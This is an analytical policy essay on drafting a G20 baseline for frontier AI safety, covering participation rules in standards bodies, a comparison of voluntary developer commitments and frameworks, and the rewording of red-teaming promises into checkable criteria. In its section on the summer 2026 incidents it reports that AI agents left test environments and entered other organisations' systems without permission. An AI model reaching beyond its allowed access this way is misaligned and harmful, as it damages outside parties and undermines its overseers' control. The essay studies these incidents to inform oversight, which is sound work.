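Independent assessment is the closest thing to a practice that a baseline could include. The AI Security Institute was due to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in December 2026. If it does, the talks will start from a draft that no AI developer wrote.

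The plan needs the agreement of countries that may not want it. Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* notes that the United States stayed away from the Johannesburg summit in 2025 and declined to join its declaration. The G20's record on AI is more cooperative than that suggests. Turobov (2025), in *The G20’s Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, describes an analysis of 71 official documents from 2016 to 2024 that found no language of race or rivalry in their passages on AI governance. But diplomats seldom put rivalry in a communiqué, and the AI principles that the G20 adopted in 2019 were non-binding, so this record doesn't show that members could agree on technical standards that cost companies money.

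enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of reporting by Politico, quotes a senior British figure who wants "a coalition of the willing". It says that few people know what form the compact will take, and that Burnham is expected to avoid any big move in Miami and begin private talks instead. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) also urges Britain to help middle powers cooperate. A coalition like this is easier to build than a global agreement, but one without the United States would exclude the home government of most frontier developers.

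Britain can't compel those developers either. Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model from the AI Security Institute in 2026, according to The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*. If a convener's experts see only the models that companies choose to show them, the convener will have trouble writing a rule about access.

Burnham has said that elected governments should make the fundamental decisions about frontier AI. Not every G20 member elects its government, and even elected governments represent many people who disagree with each other. So an agreement between governments still does not settle who joins the working groups.

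### Rules for keeping a process open

Standards bodies have long considered who should take part in their work. In the United States, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that write national standards, and ANSI (2025) sets out what they must do to keep their accreditation.

Under the openness rule, anyone with a direct and material interest can take part. The organisers may not impose undue financial barriers, require voters to belong to an organisation, or unreasonably restrict voting to people with technical qualifications. Under the lack-of-dominance rule, no single interest category, organisation or person may use superior strength or numbers to prevent fair consideration of other views.

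The balance rule has historically limited each interest category to a third of the members of a group that writes safety standards, and to half for other standards. The organisers must consider at least three categories: producers, users, and people with a general interest. Consultants normally belong to the same category as whoever is paying them.

SERI, which maintains a standard for electronics recyclers, divides participants into three categories: companies the standard covers, their customers, and a category for regulators, the public interest and everyone else. This scheme would transfer easily to AI, where the customers would include hospitals and banks that build on the models. Suppose a group of fifteen people is writing a baseline for frontier models, and each category can fill at most five seats. Frontier developers would be limited to five, however many of them wanted to take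 part. Independent evaluators, trade unions and civil society groups would have to share five seats with regulators, so the organisers might want to add categories.

Someone could also cheat by choosing categories that get around the balance limit. If the organisers split developers into those that publish their models' weights and those that don't, developers could hold two thirds of the seats without breaking the limit. ANSI forbids creating categories to avoid the balance rule, but this split has some justification, because open and closed developers disagree about what safety should require. Somebody has to judge whether that disagreement matters more than their shared interest in a baseline that is inexpensive to meet.

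The rules are fairly soft. A process "should" have balance, and organisers have to look for more participants if it doesn't. Nobody has to test for dominance unless an interested party complains in writing. Baron, Contreras and Larouche (2021), in *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations*, found that balance has no generally accepted definition and standards bodies apply it in very different ways. In a later version, *Balance and Standardization*, they reject the popular belief that antitrust law produced these rules. Standards bodies wanted balance so that people would accept their standards, which is a reason for developers to want it too.

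The World Trade Organization (WTO) lists six principles for international standards: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to developing countries' needs. A related WTO code gives interested parties in any member country at least 60 days to comment on a draft if they ask for it, with exceptions for problems of safety, health or the environment. An AI safety group could easily invoke the safety exception, and sometimes it would be right to, but the people who lost the chance to comment would mostly be those who had no part in drafting the standard.

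### Who sits on AI standards committees

CEN and CENELEC's joint AI committee, JTC 21, is a good test of such principles because the AI Act calls for balanced participation. The committee doesn't publish its membership, so Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn and other public sources for people who said they were members or whom others described as members. The group's *Bias baked in* (2025) reports 143 such people, of whom 54 represented corporations and 24 represented consultancies.

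It also counted the members of some national committees, which advise the national bodies that vote on the European standards.

| Committee | Industry | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| European (143 people found) | 55%, with consultancies | 16%, with think tanks | 9% |
| French | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| British (89 members) | More than half | About 20% | 2 people |

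The American companies Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the European committee. Most corporate members came from European companies, but those companies usually sent only one person each.

A newer survey suggests otherwise. In March 2025, the committee's own task group on inclusiveness sent members a questionnaire. According to the European Commission, the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. The Commission didn't say how many members answered, and the results are on a platform that outsiders can't access.

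The two counts may conflict less than they seem. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultants with industry because companies may be paying them, although it couldn't tell who their clients were. The questionnaire had a group called "independents", which a consultant might well choose. Corporations alone made up 38% of the people in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample, so industry had a majority only if consultants count as industry. The dispute may therefore depend on who pays about two dozen consultants, which an ANSI committee would have to find out.

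Neither count is complete. The Commission said in January 2025 that the committee had more than 200 experts, and *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, gives more than 300. Some people are also more willing than others to advertise committee work on LinkedIn, and consultants have an obvious reason to do so. But civil society is a small group on either count, and the gap in influence is probably larger than the gap in seats. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards.

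### Why open committees still end up unequal

The time and money needed to take part in a standards committee can keep consumer groups out, even if nobody excludes them. Experts typically pay for their own travel and hotels. Natalia Giorgi, who represents the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), says that gathering feedback while attending the meetings is a full-time job. A large company can assign an employee to it, but a charity may have to choose between the committee and its other work.

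Newcomers also have to learn a specialised language and many procedures. One expert from a non-profit waited nine months to get access to the documents, and then sat across from people who had been doing this work for twenty years.

The price of standards limits who can read them. Standards bodies sell them to fund their work, as *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) explains. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public must have access to European standards that form part of EU law, but the Commission holds that this doesn't extend to drafts, minutes or agendas. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (April 2026), the European Ombudsman wrote that important questions about this secrecy remained. Outsiders have one official chance to comment before a standard becomes final. During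 a "public enquiry", anyone in a member country can comment on the draft without belonging to a standards body, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). By then, though, the committee has settled most of the issues it considers important.

A multinational can join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch, while a small German firm can send somebody only to the German committee. One experienced participant described people from seven countries making much the same point, apparently in consensus, who turned out to have the same line manager. Small firms may also get little help taking part. Eight of the fourteen EU governments that answered a survey had no contact person to help small firms, civil society or academics take part in national standard-setting, according to the High-Level Forum on European Standardisation's *Annexes survey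 results* (2024).

The gap is wider between countries. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) lists countries of the Global Majority (roughly, Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East), Indigenous communities and small firms among the under-represented. It suggests dedicated funding, liaison roles and diversity mandates, and warns that the standards will otherwise favour the priorities of large economies and major technology firms. For example, a safety test that works only in English could pass a model that gives dangerous answers in Swahili.

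### What it costs to fill the empty seats

The EU pays some outside groups to take part in setting standards. On average, it gives about €1.37 million a year to the consumer group ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental group ECOS and €366,000 to ETUC, while Small Business Standards has received €1.65 million. These grants cover every kind of standard, so only part of the money goes to AI. The Commission says the grants offset most of the groups' costs, but Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the funding often falls short.

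The grants have paid for more than attendance at meetings. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk management, ANEC has experts in every working group, and ETUC chairs the task group on inclusiveness. But none of these organisations has a vote on the final standards, and they don't automatically get into the ISO and IEC committee, where many of the drafts originate. Following the work at both the European and international levels would double their workload.

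Paying a dozen outsiders a proper salary for a year to work on a frontier baseline would cost very little compared with training a model. It is harder to decide where the money should come from, because evaluators and charities that depend on developers' grants may hesitate to annoy them. A common fund that no single developer controls would help. Publishing drafts would cost even less. The Commission argues that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, but that argument doesn't apply to a group that doesn't plan to sell its baseline.

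Corporate Europe Observatory also wanted the Commission to apply the stricter rules it has for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied, reasonably, that this would exclude every company that provides AI. Making members disclose who pays them would not exclude those companies, although some consultants might leave.

More participants make the work slower, because a fair process has to answer each one's objections. If the group needs a usable text in six months, it may have to limit its first baseline to a few practices instead of limiting the number of participants.

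Some countries are trying to build their own expertise. On 27 October 2026, the Eswatini Standards Authority and the company AICE Africa launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence in Mbabane. The centre plans to train auditors, regulators and standards officers, and to set up a laboratory to test AI systems, taking account of African languages, data and infrastructure, according to allAfrica. The laboratory would also produce an African AI Standards Baseline Report, and the partners hope to bring African experience into global standards, The Standard reports.

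This could do more for participation than a travel grant, because a delegate with test results is harder to ignore than one with only an opinion. It will also take much longer. The centre's first job is to modernise the standards authority, and the laboratory is still a proposal. The centre can't offer certification until it has validated methods, qualified staff and accreditation. Its next public milestone is a summit in July 2027, by which time the G20 working groups may be well into their drafts.

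### How the wider public can be heard

Most people will never join a committee, and many will never hear that one exists, so organisers usually seek their views through a written consultation. The EU's consultation on its code of practice for general-purpose AI drew 430 submissions. Consultations cost little to run and let anyone point out a mistake, but the people who respond are mostly those who already follow the subject, and the organisers can ignore what they say.

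For a citizens' panel, by contrast, the organisers choose ordinary people, usually by lot, so that the group resembles the population. The members hear from experts, question them, discuss the matter and make recommendations. In *The Last Vote*, Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025) propose matching the method to the level of risk: consultation for low risks, citizens' panels for medium risks, and, for high risks, a formal decision shared with affected groups, who could veto it. They admit that such processes take a lot of resources and that it's unclear how to identify a community's legitimate representatives. Developers also seem unlikely to accept the veto voluntarily.

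Such exercises have had modest effects so far. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for how a chatbot should behave. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting rules, and the following year it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. But the participants had no say in when the company should stop training or delay a release, and Anthropic decided which of their ideas to keep.

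A panel on a safety baseline would need a narrower question, such as how much evidence of safety people want before a company releases a model that might help with a cyber attack. The group writing the baseline would also have to promise to adopt the panel's recommendation or explain in public why it hadn't.

### Expertise and dangerous information

Developers need seats because much of the work requires highly technical people. The Commission argues that industry should play a central role in writing standards for this reason. A similar objection to including trade unionists or randomly chosen citizens is that they don't know how to evaluate a frontier model.

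Yet experts can all miss the same thing. ISO and IEC defined risk mainly as risk to the organisation, so a company could have weighed harm to people's rights against its own opportunities and profit. A member of both the international and the European committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that nobody had challenged the definition internationally until the Europeans looked at it with a law in mind. The Commission later found ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, unsuitable for the AI Act's rules on quality management, partly because of its definition of risk. The Eswatini centre plans to draw on the same standard. The people who raised the problem were experts too, but someone with no knowledge of machine learning could have asked whose risk the definition covered. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 also delayed work on the European standard by more than a year.

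Some questions are about values and have no technical answer. *Standardised bias?* describes the dilemma this creates for standards bodies. They can settle these questions themselves, which they arguably have no right to do, or seek agreement among people whose interests conflict, which may be impossible. Leaving the public out doesn't solve this, because engineers then settle the questions without acknowledging that they are about values.

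Dangerous information is a better reason to exclude people, but it applies to a small part of the work. A group doesn't need to read a model's answers to decide that an independent tester must check whether the model helps someone make a pathogen, how many weeks the tester gets, and what result should stop a release. If a threshold would itself reveal something dangerous, such as which step of making a weapon the model is good at, the group could leave that threshold to a few people with the kind of clearance that Nguyen and colleagues want for the most sensitive test results. The full group would choose these people, check that they don't all come from developers, and decide what they have to report back.

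## Drawing a first text from commitments already made

A newly formed group can avoid arguing about whether outside testing should happen at all if it starts its baseline from commitments that many developers have already made in public. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised "internal and external red-teaming", in which testers attack a model to find out what harm it could do. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which describes this and seven other promises as "current best practices". A company that signed it can't easily claim that outside testing is impossible. It can still argue about how many weeks the testers get and what they may see, but the group has to settle those questions anyway, and a developer that wants to offer two days has to justify that to the rest of the group.

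A public promise may also carry some legal weight. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* mentions the argument that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could punish a developer that breaks its public promises. If so, developers have more reason to take seriously a promise they have already made than a new proposal from a committee.

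### Six voluntary texts

| Text | Date | Companies | Origin | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July and September 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI; then Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability | Secured by the US government | Eight promises on testing, security and openness |
| Hiroshima code | 30 October 2023 | Open to any organisation | Agreed by the G7 governments | Eleven actions |
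| Seoul commitments | 21 May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu; four more later | Announced by the British and South Korean governments | Safety frameworks with risk thresholds |
| New Delhi commitments | 19 February 2026 | Global developers and Indian companies such as Sarvam | Announced by the Indian government | Data on how people use AI; tests in more languages |
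| White House Accord | 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Drafted by Meta's chief executive | Four layers of controls and audits |
| Dumfries House Principles | 4 December 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others | Confidential talks run by a charity | Ten principles |

Seven companies made the original White House commitments on 21 July 2023 (ANSI, *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust*, 2023), and eight more joined on 12 September (The White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). The full text (The White House, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, 2023) is fairly detailed on what testers should look for, including whether a model can help with biological weapons or cyber attacks, or copy itself.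 But the promises about particular models cover only those more powerful overall than any on the market at the time, including GPT-4, so they did not apply to a new model that merely equalled the best existing one. The Seoul commitments closed this gap by covering models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones.

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, began work on the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* in May 2023 and agreed on it that October, according to National Law Review (2023). Governments adopted the code, so it did not need developers' signatures. It includes much of what is in the White House commitments and adds several items, including incident reports and safeguards for personal data and copyrighted material. Most of its actions are qualified by "should" or "as appropriate".

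The Seoul commitments go furthest on what happens when a model turns out to be dangerous. Each developer must set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how it chose them. It also promises not to develop or deploy a model at all if it can't keep the risk below those thresholds. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

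At the New Delhi summit, India's minister for electronics and information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced "two significant commitments" but listed four, the last three of which were much the same (transcript in Digital Watch, *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*, 2026). Companies would share anonymous, aggregated data on how people use AI, to inform policy on jobs, and would test their systems in more languages and settings, especially in poorer countries. Vaishnaw called the company leaders to the stage by first name, including Sundar, Sam and Dario, presumably the heads of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

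The White House Accord began at a state dinner for China's president, where Mark Zuckerberg of Meta sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson and talked about AI regulation. Zuckerberg then spoke to Jensen Huang of Nvidia and shared a draft with other executives before they all met President Trump the following week, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). Zuckerberg and Huang had publicly opposed a federal standards body, and they did much to produce the text that Washington adopted instead. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

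Under the Accord, each company should also monitor its models and have an internal team check that the monitoring works, in addition to having the outside auditor and the board committee. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the text doesn't specify what an auditor must test or who the auditors will be. The Accord is voluntary, but LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines that followed in December binding, and adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed a deadline.

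The Dumfries House Principles were also developed in private, through what IT-Online (2026) describes as "further confidential discussions" after the September meeting. King Charles spoke of robust debate and some disagreement, but outsiders can't tell what the companies disagreed about or which ideas they persuaded each other to drop. So at least the two most recent texts came out of closed talks. The official White House and Seoul texts of 2023 and 2024 don't identify who drafted them. The Hiroshima code includes a promise of open consultation on future updates, which the other texts don't.

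### What twelve company frameworks have in common

Developers' own safety frameworks add detail that the joint texts lack. METR compared the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025 and recorded which of nine elements each contained.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Frameworks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 | |
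| A process for updating the framework | 12 | |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| When and how often to test | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

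Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 had all nine elements, which seems a solid basis for a baseline, at least among the largest developers. A group that accepted only what all twelve frameworks share would keep just safeguards, oversight and updates, which are so general that a developer could hardly write a framework without them. It would lose the thresholds and the conditions for stopping, which are the main parts of an "if-then" policy.

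The frameworks also differ in which risks they cover. Meta's and G42's deal only with cyber attacks and with biological or chemical weapons. Google DeepMind's adds harmful manipulation and models that act against their developers' intentions, while Cohere's concentrates on more everyday harms such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination. (Cohere mostly sells to businesses, which may explain the choice, but a hospital hoping for a rule on biological weapons wouldn't find one there.)

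Two frameworks may contain the same element but define it differently. Both OpenAI and Microsoft have a "High" threshold for biological weapons. OpenAI's applies when a model gives meaningful help to a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background), compared with the tools available in 2021. Microsoft's applies when a model gives meaningful help to someone of medium skill, such as a person with a science education, or helps an expert with a new kind of threat. Help for a low-skilled attacker falls under Microsoft's higher "Critical" level. METR's comparison correctly counts both companies as having capability thresholds, but a baseline that required only "a threshold" would let each company keep its own.

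METR's figures are also out of date. The eight frameworks with conditions for halting development include version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but two months after METR published the comparison, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training. Several other developers have also revised their frameworks. A drafting group would need to redo the count using the current versions, then ask each developer to confirm that it still stands by what it wrote.

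### Counting practices across the texts

The group could turn the joint texts into a draft by listing every safety practice in them and marking which texts include each one. The table below marks a practice only where the wording clearly supports it. The New Delhi marks are based on the minister's announcement, and the Dumfries House marks on published quotations and summaries. The table omits promises to fund research or to use AI against climate change, because they are hard to treat as a minimum for safety.

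| Practice | White House 2023 | Hiroshima | Seoul | New Delhi | Accord | Dumfries House | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test or monitor models for severe risks | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | | 4 |
| Work on shared standards or best practices | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | | 4 |
| Have outsiders test models | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | 3 |
| Protect model weights from theft | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | 3 |
| Report publicly on abilities and limits | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | 3 |
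| Share information about risks | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | 3 |
| Help users recognise AI-made content | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | 3 |
| Assign responsibility for risk inside the company | | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | | 3 |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | ✓ | | ✓ | | | | 2 |
| Set risk thresholds and hold back models that exceed them | | | ✓ | | | | 1 |
| Report incidents | | ✓ | | | | | 1 |
| Run tests in secure environments | | ✓ | | | | | 1 |
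| Have an outside auditor check internal controls | | | | | ✓ | | 1 |
| Keep models from entering systems in unintended ways | | | | | ✓ | | 1 |
| Test in several languages | | | | ✓ | | | 1 |

Some of these marks were close calls. The Accord's auditor checks a company's controls and might never test the model, so the Accord gets no mark for outside testing. The Hiroshima code only encourages companies to consider rewards for people who find flaws. In 2023 the companies committed "generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, which is too vague to count as assigning responsibility. The Dumfries House phrase "transparent by design" doesn't oblige anyone to publish a report.

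The draft shrinks quickly as practices are required to appear in more texts. Fifteen practices appear in at least one of the six texts, eight in at least three, two in at least four, and none in all six. Counting the four close calls as matches would raise the number in at least three texts to nine and the number in at least four to five, but there would still be none in all six.

The result is empty partly because of which texts happen to be in the table. The New Delhi text was about languages and jobs, and the Dumfries House text was about principles, so neither was likely to mention the security of model weights. Without those two, every remaining text would include testing for severe risks and working on shared standards, but a developer could meet both commitments by keeping a small testing team and attending some meetings. If a commitment must appear in every text, the narrowest text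 limits what goes into the baseline, and anyone who wanted a weak baseline would only need to add another narrow text.

Requiring a promise to appear in half the texts has the opposite weakness, because a promise marked in three texts may be one idea copied twice. The second paragraph of the Seoul commitments repeats the eight White House promises of 2023 almost word for word. The Hiroshima code is also related to those promises. Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* welcomes the code partly because "it builds on existing commitments", including those made at the White House.

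If the group treats these three texts as a single source, four sources remain, and only three practices appear in at least half of them: testing for severe risks, working on shared standards, and assigning responsibility inside the company. External testing, the security of model weights, and public reporting no longer meet that threshold, even though the practices haven't changed and no developer has withdrawn a promise.

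The signatories overlap as well. Nine of the original sixteen Seoul companies had already made the White House commitments, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed commitments in 2023, at Seoul and in September 2026. Counting the Paris call of November 2026, which includes "some independent testing", would give outside testing a fourth mark, but four of the call's signatories (Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere) had already promised outside testing at Seoul.

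Counting companies makes more sense than counting texts. The six Accord signatories, Amazon and Microsoft have all promised outside testing at least once. Nvidia did so in September 2023, xAI at Seoul, and the other six in July 2023. All eight have also promised to protect model weights, report publicly, share information, label AI-made content and reward people who find flaws. The result changes most for risk thresholds, which appear in only one of the six texts, though at least seven of the eight companies signed it. Counting texts would have excluded this promise, the most demanding in the collection, even though nearly every major American developer had made it.

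Counting companies still takes some care, because a promise from 2023 may have covered different models from one made in 2024. The White House commitments were also meant to last only until regulations covering much the same issues came into force, so a company could argue that some of its promises have lapsed. The count also leaves out Chinese developers, except those like Zhipu that signed at Seoul. But a drafting group needs to know how many developers would have to go back on their word to reject a practice, and the count shows that.

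### Whether the draft inherits the developers' point of view

Developers helped shape most of these commitments, so a baseline built on them may recreate the problem it was meant to solve. For example, the Accord's clause on auditors, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), has them assess whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", but the company decides what those controls are intended to do. If it built a filter to catch only the crudest requests for help with a nerve agent, and the filter caught them, an auditor could truthfully report that the filter was operating as intended.

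The texts also omit things that outsiders would probably ask for. None of the four detailed texts guarantees testers a minimum amount of time or a version of the model without its safety measures, although the 2023 British guide recommended both. Under the Seoul commitments, developers should take "input from trusted actors", including governments, when they define thresholds, but they assess for themselves whether a model has crossed one.

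A text adopted by governments can have this problem too. The Hiroshima code covers more than the White House commitments made three months earlier, with clauses on incidents, secure testing and copyright, but it is softer and has no thresholds. Involving governments seems to have made the list longer but not stricter. This is only one comparison, and the G7 started from a text that the companies had already accepted, so we can't tell from it what governments would have written on their own.

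If the group threw out every existing commitment, the developers' staff, who have the most time for drafting, could still write the new ones, with fewer people watching and no earlier promises to hold them to. Starting from the existing commitments at least prevents a company from quietly opening the negotiation by offering less than it has already accepted.

That doesn't deal with the influence of a first draft, though. People tend to argue about the clauses in front of them, and nobody defends the ones that are missing. So on its first day the group should also have a second list, written by the members who don't work for developers, of practices that no commitment contains. It would include longer access for testers and an auditor who judges whether the controls are good enough. If both lists get the same time, developers have to explain why they object to a new practice, just as outsiders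 have to explain why it is needed. However the lists are arranged, outsiders will still miss things that only a developer's staff would know to ask about.

### The summer 2026 incidents as a test

Commitments also reflect the dangers their writers had in mind. In summer 2026, several developers disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own using tools such as a web browser, had reached external computer systems during testing. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments.

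Suppose a developer had kept every promise it made at the White House in 2023. It would have tested its models for cyber abilities, but such incidents can happen during that kind of work. It would have protected its model weights, but that security is meant to prevent theft and does little to contain an agent. It would have published a report on each major new model it released, but a model still in testing might never be released. The promise most likely to help would have been the one to work toward sharing information about dangerous capabilities, which might have led the developer to warn the others after its first incident.

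The 2023 commitments included testing models for tool use and self-replication, but they treated these as abilities to measure and apparently didn't cover how to run the tests safely. The company frameworks have a similar gap. In METR's description, the usual cyber threat is a malicious person who uses a model to attack someone, whereas in these incidents the developer itself was running the model. Some frameworks, including those of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Naver and xAI, do cover loss of control, misalignment or autonomous models, but a baseline limited to what most frameworks share could easily miss these risks.

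Two of the six texts deal with the problem more directly. Under the Hiroshima code, testing "should take place in secure environments", and developers should work towards reporting incidents to one another and to the authorities. Signatories of the Accord, which came after the incidents, agree to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Each of these three practices appears in only one text, so a draft limited to practices found in at least half the texts would have left them all out.

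The age of the commitments is therefore only part of the problem. A text from 2023 already had the clause on secure testing, but the counting rule would have excluded it. Counting companies works somewhat better, because six of the eight major American developers signed the Accord and accepted its clause on unintended access. But that clause specifies a result, not how to achieve it. A developer could sign it in good faith, connect a test to the internet by mistake, and learn what its model had done only when the owner of a damaged system got in touch.

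Before adopting its draft, the group could also go through the serious incidents of the past year and ask, for each one, which practice would have prevented it or limited the damage. It would then add any such practice missing from the draft, however few texts mention it. For the 2026 incidents, the group would probably add a rule that testers cut an agent off from outside systems unless someone has approved the connection, and another that the developer promptly tells the owner of any system the agent enters.

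Critics could fairly object that the review covers only failures that have already occurred. For harms that haven't happened yet, such as a pandemic started with a model's help, the group still needs the thresholds in the Seoul commitments and the company frameworks. But developers should find the review hard to resist. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have each already disclosed such incidents, so a rule on reporting them would mostly require their competitors to do the same.

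## Wording a baseline so that outsiders can check it

Most practices in a first draft will still be promises, which outsiders can't check until someone specifies what would count as keeping them. A criterion is a baseline practice worded so that an outsider can judge from evidence whether a developer meets it. It specifies who must do what, when, and to what degree, and what evidence will show that they have done it.

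Any restaurant can claim to keep the promise "Restaurants should store food safely." A criterion is something an inspector can check, such as "Every restaurant keeps its raw meat below 5°C at all times and records the fridge temperature twice a day." The inspector can measure the fridge temperature and read the records for the days without an inspection. Without the records, a restaurant could switch the fridge on just for the visit.

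### Rewriting the Seoul promise on red-teaming

At the Seoul summit, developers promised "external red-teaming of frontier AI models and systems for severe and novel threats", as well as red-teaming by their own staff. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the Seoul commitments to "help the public to judge whether individual companies are doing enough", according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The public would struggle to do that with this promise, because a developer could interpret most of it in its own favour:

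- An "external" tester could be a stranger, a long-standing contractor or somebody who left the company last month.
- The promise doesn't specify whether testers must examine every frontier model, or whether an updated version of an old model counts as a new one.
- If a threat has to be both severe and novel, a developer could skip ransomware, which does a lot of damage but has been around for decades.
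- The testing could happen before or after release, and it could last an afternoon.
- Nobody has to publish the results or act on them.

The rest of the Seoul text doesn't help outsiders much. In AGORA's copy, developers should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", and should explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks. A developer could satisfy the second clause by writing that no outsiders take part.

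The table shows one way to turn the promise into a criterion. The numbers are illustrative, and a real group would have to argue about each one.

| Part | Illustrative criterion |
|---|---|
| Who must act | Any company that plans to release a frontier model, including a major update |
| What they must do | Have at least two outside teams try to make the model help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, or act against its operators' instructions |
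| Independence | An outside body assigns the teams. Neither team got more than a quarter of its income from the developer in the past two years, and the developer can't veto what they publish |
| Access | The teams get the product as users will see it, and a version without safety measures that they can fine-tune |
| Time | Each team gets 20 working days, counting only days on which its access works |
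| When | The teams deliver their results before the developer decides whether to release the model |
| Evidence | Within 30 days of release, each team publishes its dates, access, methods and findings, and marks anything it left out as dangerous. The developer publishes what it changed in response, or why it changed nothing |

A baseline needs to define independence in detail because the word "external" is easy to abuse. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes research on early AI audits, which found that many supposedly external audits were hybrids in which the developer chose and paid the auditor, defined the scope, and could sometimes veto the publication of bad results. Under the criterion above, the developer might still pay, but it couldn't choose the team or stop it from publishing its results. However, few organisations have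 the staff and computing power for this work, and the limit on income might exclude a new evaluator that has only one customer.

How much access evaluators should have is harder to settle. Ziosi and colleagues cite studies suggesting that testers who see only a model's answers miss some of the risks. But deeper access can include a version without safety measures, which is also the version a thief would most want. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer could train its model on them. Ziosi and colleagues call the problem of protecting both sides "mutual privacy" and find that researchers have barely explored it.

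A hospital that had never spoken to the developer could check most of this criterion by reading the reports and comparing a few dates. It would still need expert help to judge whether the testers tried hard enough and whether the developer had a good reason for changing nothing.

### Requiring a process or an outcome

The red-teaming criterion mainly requires a process. The group could instead require an outcome, for example that no outside team gets usable instructions for a nerve agent from the finished product. An outcome is closer to what the public cares about, since a developer could follow a process exactly and still release a dangerous model. Requiring an outcome also lets developers look for cheaper or better ways to achieve it.

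People can only check an outcome if they can measure it. But small differences in the wording of a question can produce large differences in test results, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. For example, a model may respond differently to a question about an explosive device than to one about homemade fireworks. So if a team finds no problems, the model may be safe, or the team may have asked the wrong questions.

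Requiring an outcome works better when somebody will notice a failure in time. The White House Accord's clause on not accessing systems in unintended ways requires an outcome, and the owner of a system can sometimes tell that an intruder has got in. With a biological weapon, nobody would observe the outcome until it was much too late. For the most severe risks, the group should probably require a process and oblige the developer to respond publicly to the findings.

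### One floor or several tiers

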